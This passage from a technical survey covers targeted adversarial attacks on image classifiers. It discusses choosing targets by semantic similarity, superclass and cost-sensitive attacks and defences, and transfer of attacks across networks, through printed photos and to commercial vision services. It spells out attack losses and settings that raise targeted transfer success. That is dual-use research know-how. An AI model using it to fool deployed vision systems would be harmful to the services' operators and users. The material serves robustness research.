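The table depends on the measure of similarity. *Similarity-driven adversarial testing of neural networks* (Filus and Domańska, 2024) uses the network's class weights and WordNet. Their code, *Similarity-driven adversarial testing of deep networks* (2023), offers two WordNet scores, based on path length and Wu–Palmer similarity. A table made from a network's own weights shows how that network arranges the classes, but the table differs between networks, which again makes their results hard to compare.

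WordNet doesn't depend on the network, but someone has to match each label to the right entry by hand, and distant classes often have equal scores. For example, the nearest shared ancestor of a golden retriever and a garbage truck is "whole", and the retriever has the same Wu–Palmer similarity to every other class at the truck's level with which it shares that nearest ancestor. When several classes tie for the lowest similarity, the target depends on how the sorting program orders them.

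Filus and Cruz-Duarte instead used language models to turn each class name into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine between two embeddings measures how similar the names are in meaning. They took embeddings from BERT and TinyLlama, which learned from text, and from CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text. This method needs no matching by hand and gives a continuous score, but names can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine.

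### Similar and dissimilar targets compared

Filus and Cruz-Duarte tested the four sources of similarity (WordNet and the three models) on three ImageNet classifiers: MobileNetV2, EfficientNetV2B0 and ResNet50V2. The pictures came from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The five attacks were FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the momentum iterative method (which carries part of each step's direction over to the next) and SPSA (which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs).

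The table gives the targeted success rate (the share of pictures classified as the chosen class), averaged over all 15 combinations of attack and classifier.

| Source of similarity | Most similar target | Least similar target |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet (Wu–Palmer) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| CLIP | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| TinyLlama | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The paper's printed formula for targeted success has its inequality reversed, so it counts the pictures that miss the target. It would give the strongest attack a score near zero, so the reported figures make sense only if they count the pictures that hit the target.

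Similar targets were easier with every source. WordNet and CLIP found the easiest similar targets, and CLIP found the hardest dissimilar ones. But the averages combine attacks that almost always succeed with attacks that seldom do. Averaging the published results over the three classifiers for each attack gives a clearer picture:

| Attack | CLIP, similar | CLIP, dissimilar | WordNet, similar | WordNet, dissimilar |
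|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Momentum iterative | 98% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 34% | 4% | 33% | 13% |
| SPSA | 26% | 0.3% | 28% | 5% |
| FGSM | 19% | 0.3% | 19% | 3% |

PGD reached nearly every target, so the choice of target made no difference. The three weakest attacks together succeeded 26% of the time with similar targets chosen with CLIP and 1.4% of the time with dissimilar ones. The choice therefore matters mainly when the attack is weak. It should also matter for a strong attack with a small enough budget, since Carlini and Wagner found that remote classes need larger changes even when the attack always succeeds.

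"Weak" here describes how an attack performed in this experiment. The low rates for Carlini and Wagner's attack probably reflect the settings used here, since their own version reached every target on Inception v3. FGSM was weak only at reaching its target. It changed about 90% of the labels whatever the target, much like the one-step attacks of 2016.

Filus and Cruz-Duarte also measured how far the labels had moved, using a score that ranks the wrong classes by how similar their weights in the network are to those of the true class. The nearest class scores 0.001 and the most remote scores 1, so a class drawn at random should average about 0.5. With dissimilar targets, the highest average for any combination of attack and network was 0.57 for CLIP and 0.49 for WordNet. PGD hit nearly all its targets, so the targets can't have averaged much higher than these figures. By this measure, the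 classes least similar in meaning are about as remote from the true class as random ones.

That result is less odd than it sounds, because most pairs of ImageNet classes have almost unrelated weights, and the exact order of those pairs probably means little. But it weakens the argument for calling these targets a worst case. The experiment included neither random nor least-likely targets, so it doesn't show that the table's dissimilar classes are harder to reach than either. The table does offer repeatability, since two laboratories can use the same targets on different networks.

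### Leaving the superclass

An attacker who only wants to avoid a mild error doesn't need to aim at a single class. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma et al., 2021) defines a hierarchical adversarial example as one that the classifier assigns to a different superclass, so a husky labelled as any non-dog counts but one labelled as a malamute doesn't. The paper's attack runs targeted PGD on each class outside the true superclass in turn until one attempt succeeds.

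Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022), in *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, made this faster by trying the outside classes with the highest logits first. They also designed attacks that need only one run and no fixed target. If $S$ is the superclass of the true class, three of the losses that these attacks raise are

$$L_{\max} = \max_{j \notin S} z_j - \max_{i \in S} z_i$$

$$L_{\text{sum}} = \max_{j \notin S} z_j - \sum_{i \in S} z_i$$

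$$L_{\text{LSE}} = \max_{j \notin S} z_j - \log \sum_{i \in S} e^{z_i}$$

All three raise the strongest class outside the superclass, but they differ in how they lower the classes inside it. The first lowers only the class that currently leads, the second lowers all of them equally, and the third lowers all of them but concentrates on the most probable.

A more obvious loss, the sum of the cross-entropy losses of all the classes in $S$, works badly. The table shows why, using the earlier three-class example with logits of 5 for "husky", 4 for "malamute" and −3 for "airliner". It gives the derivative of each loss with respect to each logit when the two dog classes form the superclass.

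| Loss | Husky | Malamute | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| LSE | −0.73 | −0.27 | 1 |
| Sum of cross-entropies | 0.46 | −0.46 | 0.0005 |

The attack maximizes the loss, so with the loss in the last row it raises the husky's logit and lowers the malamute's. The total can grow without limit as the malamute's probability approaches zero, even while the husky's probability rises. On a normally trained CIFAR-100 network, 100 steps with this loss reduced the share of pictures classified into the right superclass only from 87.5% to 77.2%. The max and LSE losses reduced it to zero.

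Kumano and colleagues compared their attacks with ordinary untargeted PGD at a budget of 8. The table shows the share of pictures whose label stayed in the right superclass. For each of the first two kinds of attack, it gives the result with the best loss.

| Attack | CIFAR-100, standard training | CIFAR-100, adversarial training | ImageNet, standard training | ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
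| None | 87.5% | 76.5% | 81.7% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary untargeted | 26.5% | 43.1% | 12.2% | 26.1% |
| Superclass, one run | 0% | 26.3% | 0% | 21.7% |
| Every outside class in turn | 0% | 25.4% | 0% | 20.6% |

The best one-run loss after 100 steps was a version of the sum that multiplies each logit by its probability. Trying every outside class was only about a point better on the adversarially trained networks, and it took about 25 hours for 5,000 ImageNet pictures, compared with two minutes for a single run.

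Ordinary attacks can cause superclass errors, although Kumano and colleagues write that they cannot. On the normally trained networks, untargeted PGD moved about 70% of the CIFAR-100 pictures and 85% of the ImageNet pictures out of the right superclass. The experiment favoured PGD somewhat, because each run ended as soon as the picture left the superclass. The ImageNet superclasses also contained only 1.79 classes on average. When a class is alone in its superclass, an ordinary attack has the same goal as one that aims for a superclass error.

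The superclass attack succeeds if the network picks any class outside the true superclass, whereas the least-likely-class attack aims for one particular class, usually much further in meaning from the true one than the superclass attack requires. If the superclass is dogs, labelling a husky as a wolf is enough. Having more classes to choose from helps against networks that resist attack. On the adversarially trained ImageNet network, aiming only at the most probable outside class left 27.5% of the pictures in the right superclass, more than ordinary untargeted PGD did. Allowing five targets cut that to 21.9%. A single remote target would presumably leave more than 27.5%, though the experiment did not include one.

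### Eleven groups and a filter

Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, used much larger groups. They divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 11 on the basis of WordNet, including dogs (130 classes), birds (59), vehicles (68) and devices (172). Their attack, FilterFool, has a small network learn a change to the picture that imitates an ordinary photo filter, such as one that sharpens detail or brightens dark areas. One part of its loss keeps the result close to the filter's output. The other part, which the network also minimises, is

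$$L = \sum_{i \in S} \max(z_i, 0) - \max_{j \notin S} z_j$$

This is close to the sum loss above with its sign reversed, except that it leaves out logits that are already negative. The table compares attacks on ResNet-50 over 3,000 pictures.

| Attack | Label changed | New label in another group |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 35.8% |
| Basic iterative (untargeted) | 100% | 40.5% |
| One-step least-likely | 85.0% | 52.6% |
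| Iterative least-likely | 100% | 96.9% |
| FilterFool (log transformation) | 100% | 100% |

About 60% of the labels from the basic iterative attack stayed in the original group, compared with about 10% expected if the wrong class were drawn at random, given the sizes of the groups. The tendency was strongest for dogs, where 336 of the 390 pictures were labeled as another breed. With the iterative least-likely-class attack, the label stayed in the original group for about 3% of the pictures, partly because the least-likely class is sometimes in that group.

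The comparison with FilterFool isn't at equal strength, because FilterFool generally changes pictures more than attacks with a strict limit do. However, the log transformation alone changed only 6% of the labels. In a test with 33 viewers, about 83% of the answers reported no difference between FilterFool's pictures and ordinary filtered ones, but the viewers did not judge whether the filter had altered the original.

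A better test of the loss keeps the filter and changes only the grouping. Shamsabadi and colleagues did this by treating every class as its own group, which turns the loss into an ordinary untargeted one. With a detail-enhancing filter, the true class then stayed in ResNet-50's top five for 81.4% of the pictures, compared with 2.6% when they used the 11 groups.

Attacking a group of classes also causes a different kind of error from targeting a single remote class. The least-likely-class attack raises one class above the rest but can leave the dog classes just below it. Its semantic success rate was 95% when only the top label counted, but fell to 75% for the top five and 58% for the top ten. FilterFool's rates, with another detail-enhancing filter, were 100%, 97% and 95%. In a photo search that uses several labels per picture, lowering the whole group in the ranking would do more damage.

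### Severity against success

An attacker who aims for severe errors under a fixed perturbation budget may cause fewer errors overall. Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez measured this trade-off in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021), using photographs of 1,010 species arranged in a biological tree. They scored each error by the height of the nearest ancestor shared by the true and predicted species.

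One of their attacks uses only species at least a chosen distance away as rivals to the true one:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y} + \sum_{j \,:\, d(y,j) \geq h} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance in the tree and $h$ is the minimum distance the attacker wants. The loss leaves out the close relatives, so one of them can still become the top prediction. Another attack avoids this by comparing whole branches, each represented by its highest logit. It caused the most severe errors, on average between 0.86 and 1.67 levels higher in the tree than those of ordinary PGD, but it succeeded less often.

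Defenders can use the same tree. Jeanneret and colleagues trained a network on the broad groups first and moved down to species in stages, using adversarial pictures throughout. On average, this raised accuracy under attack by 1.85 percentage points and lowered the severity of errors by 0.17 levels. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) describes a network by Ma and colleagues that first picks the broad group and then passes the picture to a classifier specialized for that group.

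### Giving each confusion its own cost

A cost matrix can express all these fixed goals. It has a row for each true class and a column for each label the classifier can give, and each entry is the harm of that confusion. An untargeted attack corresponds to a matrix with 1 for every wrong label, and a superclass attack to one with 0 inside each group and 1 outside. A table of least similar targets corresponds to a matrix with a single 1 in each row. The least-likely-class attack has no such matrix because its target can differ between pictures of the same class.

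The entries can also differ in size and direction. An app for mushroom pickers might use these invented costs:

| True class | Labelled "poisonous mushroom" | Labelled "edible mushroom" | Labelled "airliner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushroom | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Edible mushroom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Airliner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Labelling a poisonous mushroom as edible is ten times as harmful as labelling an edible one as poisonous. No measure of similarity between classes would capture that difference, because similarity is the same in both directions.

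Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, trained networks with such a matrix and checked them by proof instead of by attack. For each picture $i$ and wrong class $j$, their method computes a guaranteed minimum, $B_{ij}$, for the gap between the true class's logit and that of $j$ under every perturbation within the budget. If $B_{ij}$ is positive, no attack within the budget can produce label $j$. The robust cost adds up the confusions that remain possible:

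$$\text{robust cost} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} C_{y_i j} \, \mathbb{1}[B_{ij} < 0]$$

$N$ is the number of pictures whose row contains a nonzero cost. Suppose the method rules out "airliner" but not "edible mushroom" for one poisonous mushroom, and rules out nothing for one edible mushroom. The first picture contributes 10 and the second 2, so the robust cost is (10 + 2)/2 = 6. The sum is cautious because an attacker can obtain only one of the remaining labels at a time.

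For training, Zhang and Evans added a penalty to the usual loss. For each picture it is proportional to

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j} C_{y_i j} \, e^{-B_{ij}}\Big)$$

The penalty grows when a heavily weighted confusion has a small or negative guaranteed gap, and confusions with zero weight add nothing to it. The table lists the share of relevant pictures without a guarantee, first for a network trained to resist all confusions equally. The pictures are handwritten digits, the budget is 0.2 on the 0–1 scale, and every confusion of concern has a weight of 1.

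| Confusions of concern | Pairs | Equal protection | Cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| Any other digit read as 1 | 9 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| 8 read as any other digit | 9 | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| Odd digit read as any other digit | 45 | 14.45% | 9.97% |

The gain was largest when few confusions mattered. The unprotected share fell by 90% for 4 read as 9, but by only 31% for the 45 pairs. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, labelling a vehicle as an animal was penalised ten times as heavily as labelling it as another vehicle, and training with these penalties lowered the robust cost from 4.18 to 3.10. The error rate on unaltered pictures also fell, from 31.8% to 26.2%, which suggests that protecting every pair equally had used up capacity needed for ordinary classification.

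Zhang and Evans's method works only for small networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, applied the idea to larger ones. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. If $p_A$ is that label's share of the copies, $p_B$ the share of its strongest rival and σ the strength of the noise, no perturbation with an L2 length below

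$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big]$$

can change the label. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the matching point on the normal distribution. The cost-sensitive version replaces the strongest rival with the strongest costly rival. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 80% for "husky", 18% for "malamute" and 2% for "airliner", the ordinary radius is 0.44. If only "airliner" matters, it rises to 0.72. In practice the shares come from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence.

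Xin and colleagues also trained networks to enlarge this radius, and tested them on photographs of skin lesions. They weighted calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse error. Their method gave guarantees for 34.4% of the cost-sensitive pictures, compared with 21.7% for the best alternative. It also recognised 41.3% of the malignant lesions, while the other smoothing methods recognised at most 25%. Even without an attack, however, the classifier still missed more than half of the malignant lesions.

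### Who sets the costs

Researchers have so far mostly made up the costs. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that digits and CIFAR-10 pictures have no obvious cost matrix. One of their matrices models a cheque forger by setting the cost of changing one digit into another to the square of the difference between them. A real bank would also care about the digit's position, since changing a 1 to a 2 matters far more in the thousands than in the pence.

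People who know the application can set better costs, but they may disagree. A patient and a hospital may weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy differently, and the ratio of 10 to 1 reflects one such judgment without indicating whose. ImageNet has 999,000 possible confusions, too many to rate one by one, so a developer would have to assign costs to groups. Groups based on meaning can hide dangerous pairs, as in Jeanneret and colleagues' example of a surveillance system that labels a robbery as running.

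The defender's losses and the attacker's gains can also differ. Zhang and Evans define costs as harm to whoever deploys the classifier, but they justify ignoring some confusions by saying that these have no value to an attacker. In the skin-lesion example, a clinic that profits from unnecessary treatment would want benign lesions labelled malignant, which is the error with the lower cost in the matrix. In the cheque example, a payee gains from a larger number and a payer from a smaller one, so a bank would need protection against both errors, but Zhang and Evans tested the two directions separately.

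A defender doesn't need to know every attacker's aims if the costs cover all the harm that each error could do, because an attacker who causes a harmless confusion achieves little. But cost-sensitive training doesn't protect against a confusion whose cost is zero, even if it is zero only because nobody thought of the harm. Giving doubtful pairs of classes a small cost instead of zero would reduce that risk, but it would also take some protection away from the pairs known to matter. Reporting ordinary robust accuracy next to the robust cost would show how much protection the network has lost elsewhere.

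## Survival on other models and through a camera

An attacker who lacks the weights of the victim network has to make the picture on another network, the source. The picture may also have to pass through a printer and a camera. The victim can still misclassify a least-likely-class picture without giving it the label the attacker chose. Early experiments counted any error as a success, and chosen labels transferred between networks at useful rates only several years later.

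### Any error on another network

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between two Inception v3 networks with different random starting weights, a third Inception v3 with a different activation function (the simple non-linear operation between layers), and an Inception v4. They altered 1,000 pictures on each network with ε = 16. The transfer rate in the table is the share of pictures that the victim network got wrong, counting only those that the source network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The last column covers all 1,000 pictures.

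| Attack | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate | Error rate on the victim, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| Basic iterative | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iterative least-likely | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

The least-likely-class attack fooled the source model best but worked worst on the victim model. Part of the difference in transfer rates may come from selection. The fast gradient sign method fails on many pictures, so the ones it succeeds on are probably easier, whereas the least-likely-class attack also fools the source model on hard pictures. The last column removes this selection effect, and the attacks stay in the same order.

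However, the last column includes ordinary mistakes, because the Inception v3 networks mislabel about 22% of unaltered pictures. Least-likely-class pictures made with another network raised the error rate to between 30% and 35%, an increase of 8 to 13 points. The basic iterative method added 21 to 29 points and the fast gradient sign method 25 to 33. The transfer rate of 9% to 15% is also slightly too high, because Kurakin and colleagues did not require the victim network to have labelled the unaltered picture correctly.

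Raising the perturbation limit ε helps against the victim model even when it barely helps against the source model. When Kurakin and colleagues raised ε from 8 to 16, the number of pictures that fooled the source model grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the victim model grew by more than 20%.

### Through a printer and a phone

In their other 2016 paper, Kurakin and colleagues printed original and altered pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light. They deliberately left the angle, distance and lighting uncontrolled. Software cropped each picture using QR codes in the corners of the page. They then ran the crops through the same Inception v3 network they had used to make the attacks.

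Each test used 102 pictures. The table gives the share of successful attacks that stopped working when the picture was photographed, meaning the network labelled it correctly again.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 16, preselected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
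| Iterative least-likely | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The first four columns use randomly chosen pictures and count only those that the attack had fooled. At ε = 16 that leaves roughly 50 to 80 pictures per attack, so a difference of a few points means little, but the gap between 12.5% and 72.2% is too large to be chance. At the same ε, the network correctly labelled 60.0% of the photographed least-likely-class pictures, not far below the 71.1% for photographs of the originals. For the fast gradient sign method, it correctly labelled 36.4% of the photographed adversarial pictures and 79.8% of the photographed originals.

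The last column shows the results when the attacker picks the most promising pictures, those for which the network assigned at least 80% probability to a wrong label before printing. This helped the fast gradient sign method, but the iterative attacks survived less often than with random pictures. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach such high confidence by finely adjusting pixel values to one another, and that printing and photographing destroy these adjustments.

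The attacks ranked in the same order of survival when the picture was changed digitally. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks. Changes in brightness and contrast undid under 20% of the least-likely-class attacks and under 5% of the other two types.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) notes that a small rotation or rescaling usually restores the original label, and concludes that a self-driving car photographing adversarial images would almost certainly not be fooled. That conclusion is too strong for the fast gradient sign method, since nearly two-thirds of the images it produced at ε = 16 were still misclassified after being photographed. Kurakin and colleagues also didn't try to make their images survive the camera, so an attacker who did could expect to fool the classifier more often.

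### How much overfitting explains

Kurakin and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that iterative attacks transfer poorly because they overfit to the source network, much as a network can memorise its training pictures. Many small steps can exploit details of one network's weights, whereas a single gradient step follows a broad slope in the loss that similar networks probably share. The results with photographs fit this explanation, because a perturbation that depends on fine details should also be easier for a camera to disrupt.

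The number of steps can't be the whole explanation. The basic iterative and least-likely-class attacks took the same number of steps of the same size, yet the basic iterative attack, which is untargeted, transferred about three times as often. The choice of target must also matter, probably because an untargeted attack lowers the score of the true class, which the victim model must rank first to be right. The least-likely-class attack mainly raises the score of a dissimilar class. If that effect is weaker on the victim model, the true class may still rank first.

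The fast gradient sign method moves nearly every pixel value by the full budget, while iterative attacks often move pixels by less. Larger perturbations transfer better, so some of the single-step method's advantage may come from perturbation size rather than from overfitting by the iterative attacks.

Small differences between networks can determine whether a particular adversarial picture transfers. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 102 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. They used two as sources and the other 100 as victims. The two sources gave the same result, transfer or no transfer, in 80% of cases, but most of that agreement came from pictures that fooled no victim. Without those pictures, agreement fell to 27%.

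Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker can't predict whether a given picture will transfer, and that transfer therefore poses little threat from attackers who can't risk failure. But their perturbations stopped very close to the source model's decision boundary, which makes this a hard test of transfer. An attacker who can use larger perturbations can push further past the boundary, and one who can try many pictures doesn't need to know in advance which will work.

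### Why chosen targets seldom transferred

To transfer, a targeted attack has to make its chosen class score higher than every other class on the victim model, including classes that may have scored low on the source model. In Katzir and Elovici's experiments, a victim model mislabelled 36% of the CIFAR-10 pictures on average, but gave the same wrong label as the source model for only 23%. For handwritten digits, the figures were 8% and 2%.

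On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, early methods hardly ever hit their targets on another model. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) ran the momentum iterative method with random targets for 20 steps, at a budget of about 18, in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*. Across twelve pairs of source and victim models, the method reached the target between 0.3% and 4.0% of the time.

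Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that much of the poor transfer of targeted attacks came from stopping too soon. Researchers had typically used 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for untargeted transfer, but targeted attacks keep improving on the victim model for much longer. With random targets, ε = 16 and cross-entropy loss, success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 rose from 26.9% after 20 steps to 42.6% after 300. Running 300 steps took about three seconds per picture.

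Replacing the loss helped even more. Zhao and colleagues used the negative of the target's logit:

$$L = -z_t$$

After 300 steps, this reached the target on DenseNet-121 72.5% of the time.

They attribute the gain to the gradient, which shrinks under cross-entropy as the source model becomes sure of the target class, but doesn't shrink under the logit loss. Since these attacks use only the gradient's sign, shrinking should matter only if rounding erases the gradient, which could happen once the target leads its rivals by about 17 logits or more. The gradient's direction also differs between the two losses. The logit loss only raises the target's logit, while cross-entropy raises it relative to whichever rivals remain strongest on the source model, and the victim model may have other strong rivals.

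The gradient of Carlini and Wagner's margin loss doesn't vanish either, but the loss did consistently worse than the plain logit loss in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so a vanishing gradient can't be the only problem. They suspect that lowering the other classes' logits interferes with raising the target's.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the logits during attacks on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target class's lead over competing classes grew quickly in the first few steps. With the logit loss, the lead kept growing, although the competing classes' logits also rose considerably. The paper adjusts the logits, for instance by dividing them by a constant, so that cross-entropy keeps increasing the lead. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) points out that the best adjustment depends on the source network, and normalises the logits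 to avoid having to choose one.

### Varied inputs and several sources

The attacks of Zhao and colleagues also randomly resized and padded the picture before computing each gradient, so the perturbation had to work at many sizes and positions. Resizing and padding alone produced substantial targeted transfer. Using only momentum or only gradient smoothing, which imitates small shifts of the picture, made little difference, but all three methods together worked best.

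Attacking several source models at once prevents the perturbation from depending on any one of them. Zhao and colleagues used three Inception models and three ResNets, with five as sources and the sixth as the victim. With the logit loss, the average success rate was 57.8% after 20 steps and 88.1% after 100. Cross-entropy reached 87.7%, so the choice of loss made little difference when the sources included models closely related to the victim.

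Targeted attacks made with a single source model succeed less often on other models. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024) adjusted finished targeted attacks for a few more steps using the source model's internal features, then averaged the resulting images. The table compares success rates for random targets at ε = 16. The last column gives the best result among all the attacks and adjustments Zeng and colleagues tested.

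| Source and victim | Cross-entropy, 20 steps (Zhao and colleagues) | Logit loss, 300 steps (Zhao and colleagues) | Best result (Zeng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 72.5% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3% | 62.7% | 74.7% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 13.1% | 43.7% | 65.2% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 2.4% | 9.4% | 20.4% |
| Inception v3 to DenseNet-121 | 0.8% | 5.3% | 13.2% |
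| VGG-16 to Inception v3 | 0% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Attacks transfer poorly both to and from Inception v3, the network behind most of the 2016 results. Zhao and colleagues suspect that its complicated design is the reason. Their attack still reached the target class on Inception v3 85.5% of the time when the five source models included two related networks, so knowing roughly what kind of network is under attack helps a great deal. Using a source model with light adversarial training also helps. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, switching to a ResNet-50 trained this way raised the logit attack's success rate on Inception v3 from 9.1% to 26.1%, before any further adjustment.

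Some later evidence goes against leaving the rival classes alone. Zeng and colleagues tested an attack that suppresses every high-confidence label, and it succeeded against DenseNet-121 slightly more often than the logit attack (74.3% against 70.0%, without adjustment).

Attackers who choose a target may also need a different method from those who accept any error. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 30 transfer attacks and found that SIA was best at causing any error, while the Bayesian Attack was best at reaching a target.

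### How the target's rank affects transfer

A random target on ImageNet has an average rank of about 500 on the source model, while the least-likely class has rank 1,000. Both Gao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found that attacks aimed at the least-likely class transfer much less often than attacks aimed at a random one. The table's column for Gao and colleagues shows their best attack, which makes the picture's internal features resemble those of a picture from the target class. They used DenseNet-121 as the source, ResNet-50 as the victim, 20 steps and a budget of about 18. Zhao and colleagues used ε = 16.

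| Target's rank on the source | Gao and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues, cross-entropy | Zhao and colleagues, logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.0% | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 76.7% | 81.3% |
| 100 | 11.2% | – | – |
| 200 | – | 49.7% | 75.0% |
| 500 | 5.1% | 43.1% | 71.0% |
| 800 | – | 37.0% | 65.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 25.1% | 52.8% |

Zhao and colleagues do not name the networks behind their figures, but the pair was probably ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, since the rates at rank 500 nearly match the 42.6% and 72.5% they report for random targets on that pair. If so, switching from a random target to the least-likely class lowered the logit attack's success rate by about 20 points. The success rate of Gao and colleagues' attack fell from 6.1% with random targets to 1.7% with the least-likely class.

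The target's rank matters less as the attack gets stronger. Between rank 2 and rank 1,000, success fell by a factor of 22 for Gao and colleagues' attack, 3.6 for cross-entropy and 1.6 for the logit loss. In Filus and Cruz-Duarte's white-box tests, the choice of target likewise mattered mainly for weak attacks. Zeng and colleagues also report that their adjustments helped more with least-likely targets than with random ones.

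The ranking of attacks can also change with the target class. Cross-entropy did better than the logit loss when the target was the runner-up class, but it reached the least-likely class less than half as often. Someone who tested only easy targets would therefore choose the wrong attack for hard ones.

These results help interpret the 2016 experiments, in which Kurakin and colleagues combined the hardest rank with cross-entropy, a single source model, 20 steps and no variation of the picture. They did not report which wrong labels the victim models gave, but if Gao and colleagues' 1.7% is any guide, very few of the transferred pictures can have received the least-likely label.

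### When the victim has different labels

All these tests used victim models with the same thousand classes as the source model. A commercial service may use its own secret list of labels, so a tester can't simply check whether it returned the ImageNet label "mug".

Zhao, Liu and Larson sent 100 altered pictures to Google Cloud Vision, which returns up to ten labels per picture. They treated labels with similar meanings as the same. The logit attack removed the true label from the list for 51% of the pictures and put the target label on it for 18%. The cross-entropy attack also removed the true label for 51%, but put the target on the list for only 7%.

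Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022) turned this into an explicit rule in *The Importance of Image Interpretation*. Labeling a mug "turnip" is an error, but labeling it "cup" is not, nor is labeling a basenji, a breed of dog, "dog". They had a person judge the service's answers for 400 pictures with random targets and ε = 16. They counted an attack as causing an error only if none of the returned labels related to the true class, and as reaching its target if at least one related to the target class.

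| Service | Outcome | Unaltered | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Error | 31.5% | 53.0% | 62.5% |
| Object detection | Target reached | 0% | 9.0% | 19.25% |
| Label detection | Error | 9.75% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| Label detection | Target reached | 0% | 4.5% | 6.25% |

Half of the 62.5% error rate for object detection was already present with the unaltered pictures. The logit loss therefore added 31 points for object detection and about 25 for label detection. The target column needs no such correction, because no unaltered picture received a label related to its target.

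*The Importance of Image Interpretation* describes label detection as a more robust service than object detection. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Label detection returned about ten labels per picture and object detection only about three, and a longer list is more likely to include something related to the true class. But a longer list is also more likely to include the target, and label detection still had fewer target hits, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

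Applying the rule requires deciding what matters in the picture. For a cup of espresso, the service returned "tableware", which is an error if the coffee matters but not if the cup does. Someone hiding the inside of their home from a classifier would gain nothing if it mistook a bedroom for a living room. The study used a single judge, so it can't show how often people would disagree about such cases.

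An attacker can also aim for a label that the source doesn't have. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, first ran ordinary pictures from the source's classes through the victim and recorded the labels it gave. If the victim tended to label pictures of cats as "leopard", the attacker could aim for "cat" on the source to get "leopard" on the victim. In their tests, source and victim each had 15 broad classes with none in common, and the attacks reliably reached a variety of targets. No judge was needed, because each target was one of the victim's own labels.

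### Where a missed target lands

An adversarial image that doesn't get its target label may keep its correct label or get a different wrong one. In Ozbulak and colleagues' study, most of the wrong labels were already among the victim model's top five predictions for the original image. However, the study kept only the smallest perturbations that succeeded, which favoured such classes.

The 400 pictures tested on Google Cloud Vision went through all 300 steps. They had 310 different target classes, yet the number of distinct labels from object detection fell from 161 to 83 after the logit attack. The service had often found people in the original pictures, but after the attack it found animals more often. Label detection began to return "art", "painting", "plant" and "grass". Zhao, Dang and Larson think the perturbations themselves may have prompted these labels, much as universal perturbations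 often lead to "brain coral". An attack that misses its target can therefore produce a label that describes neither the original picture nor the class the attacker chose.

Vision-language models connect pictures with text, so an attacker can target a class by writing its name on the picture. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) tested this on CLIP with ImageNet classes. The written word moves CLIP's representation of the picture towards the word's meaning, often far enough to produce that label. As with the attacks above, though, CLIP gave a different wrong label in a non-negligible number of cases. The success rates aren't comparable with those above because typographic attacks are visible and have no limit on how much they change the pixels.

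*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* counts every wrong label as a successful attack, because mistaking one road sign for another could be dangerous. A rule that leaves out mistakes between similar classes, such as "cup" for "mug", might leave out that error too.

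## Least-likely-class examples in adversarial training

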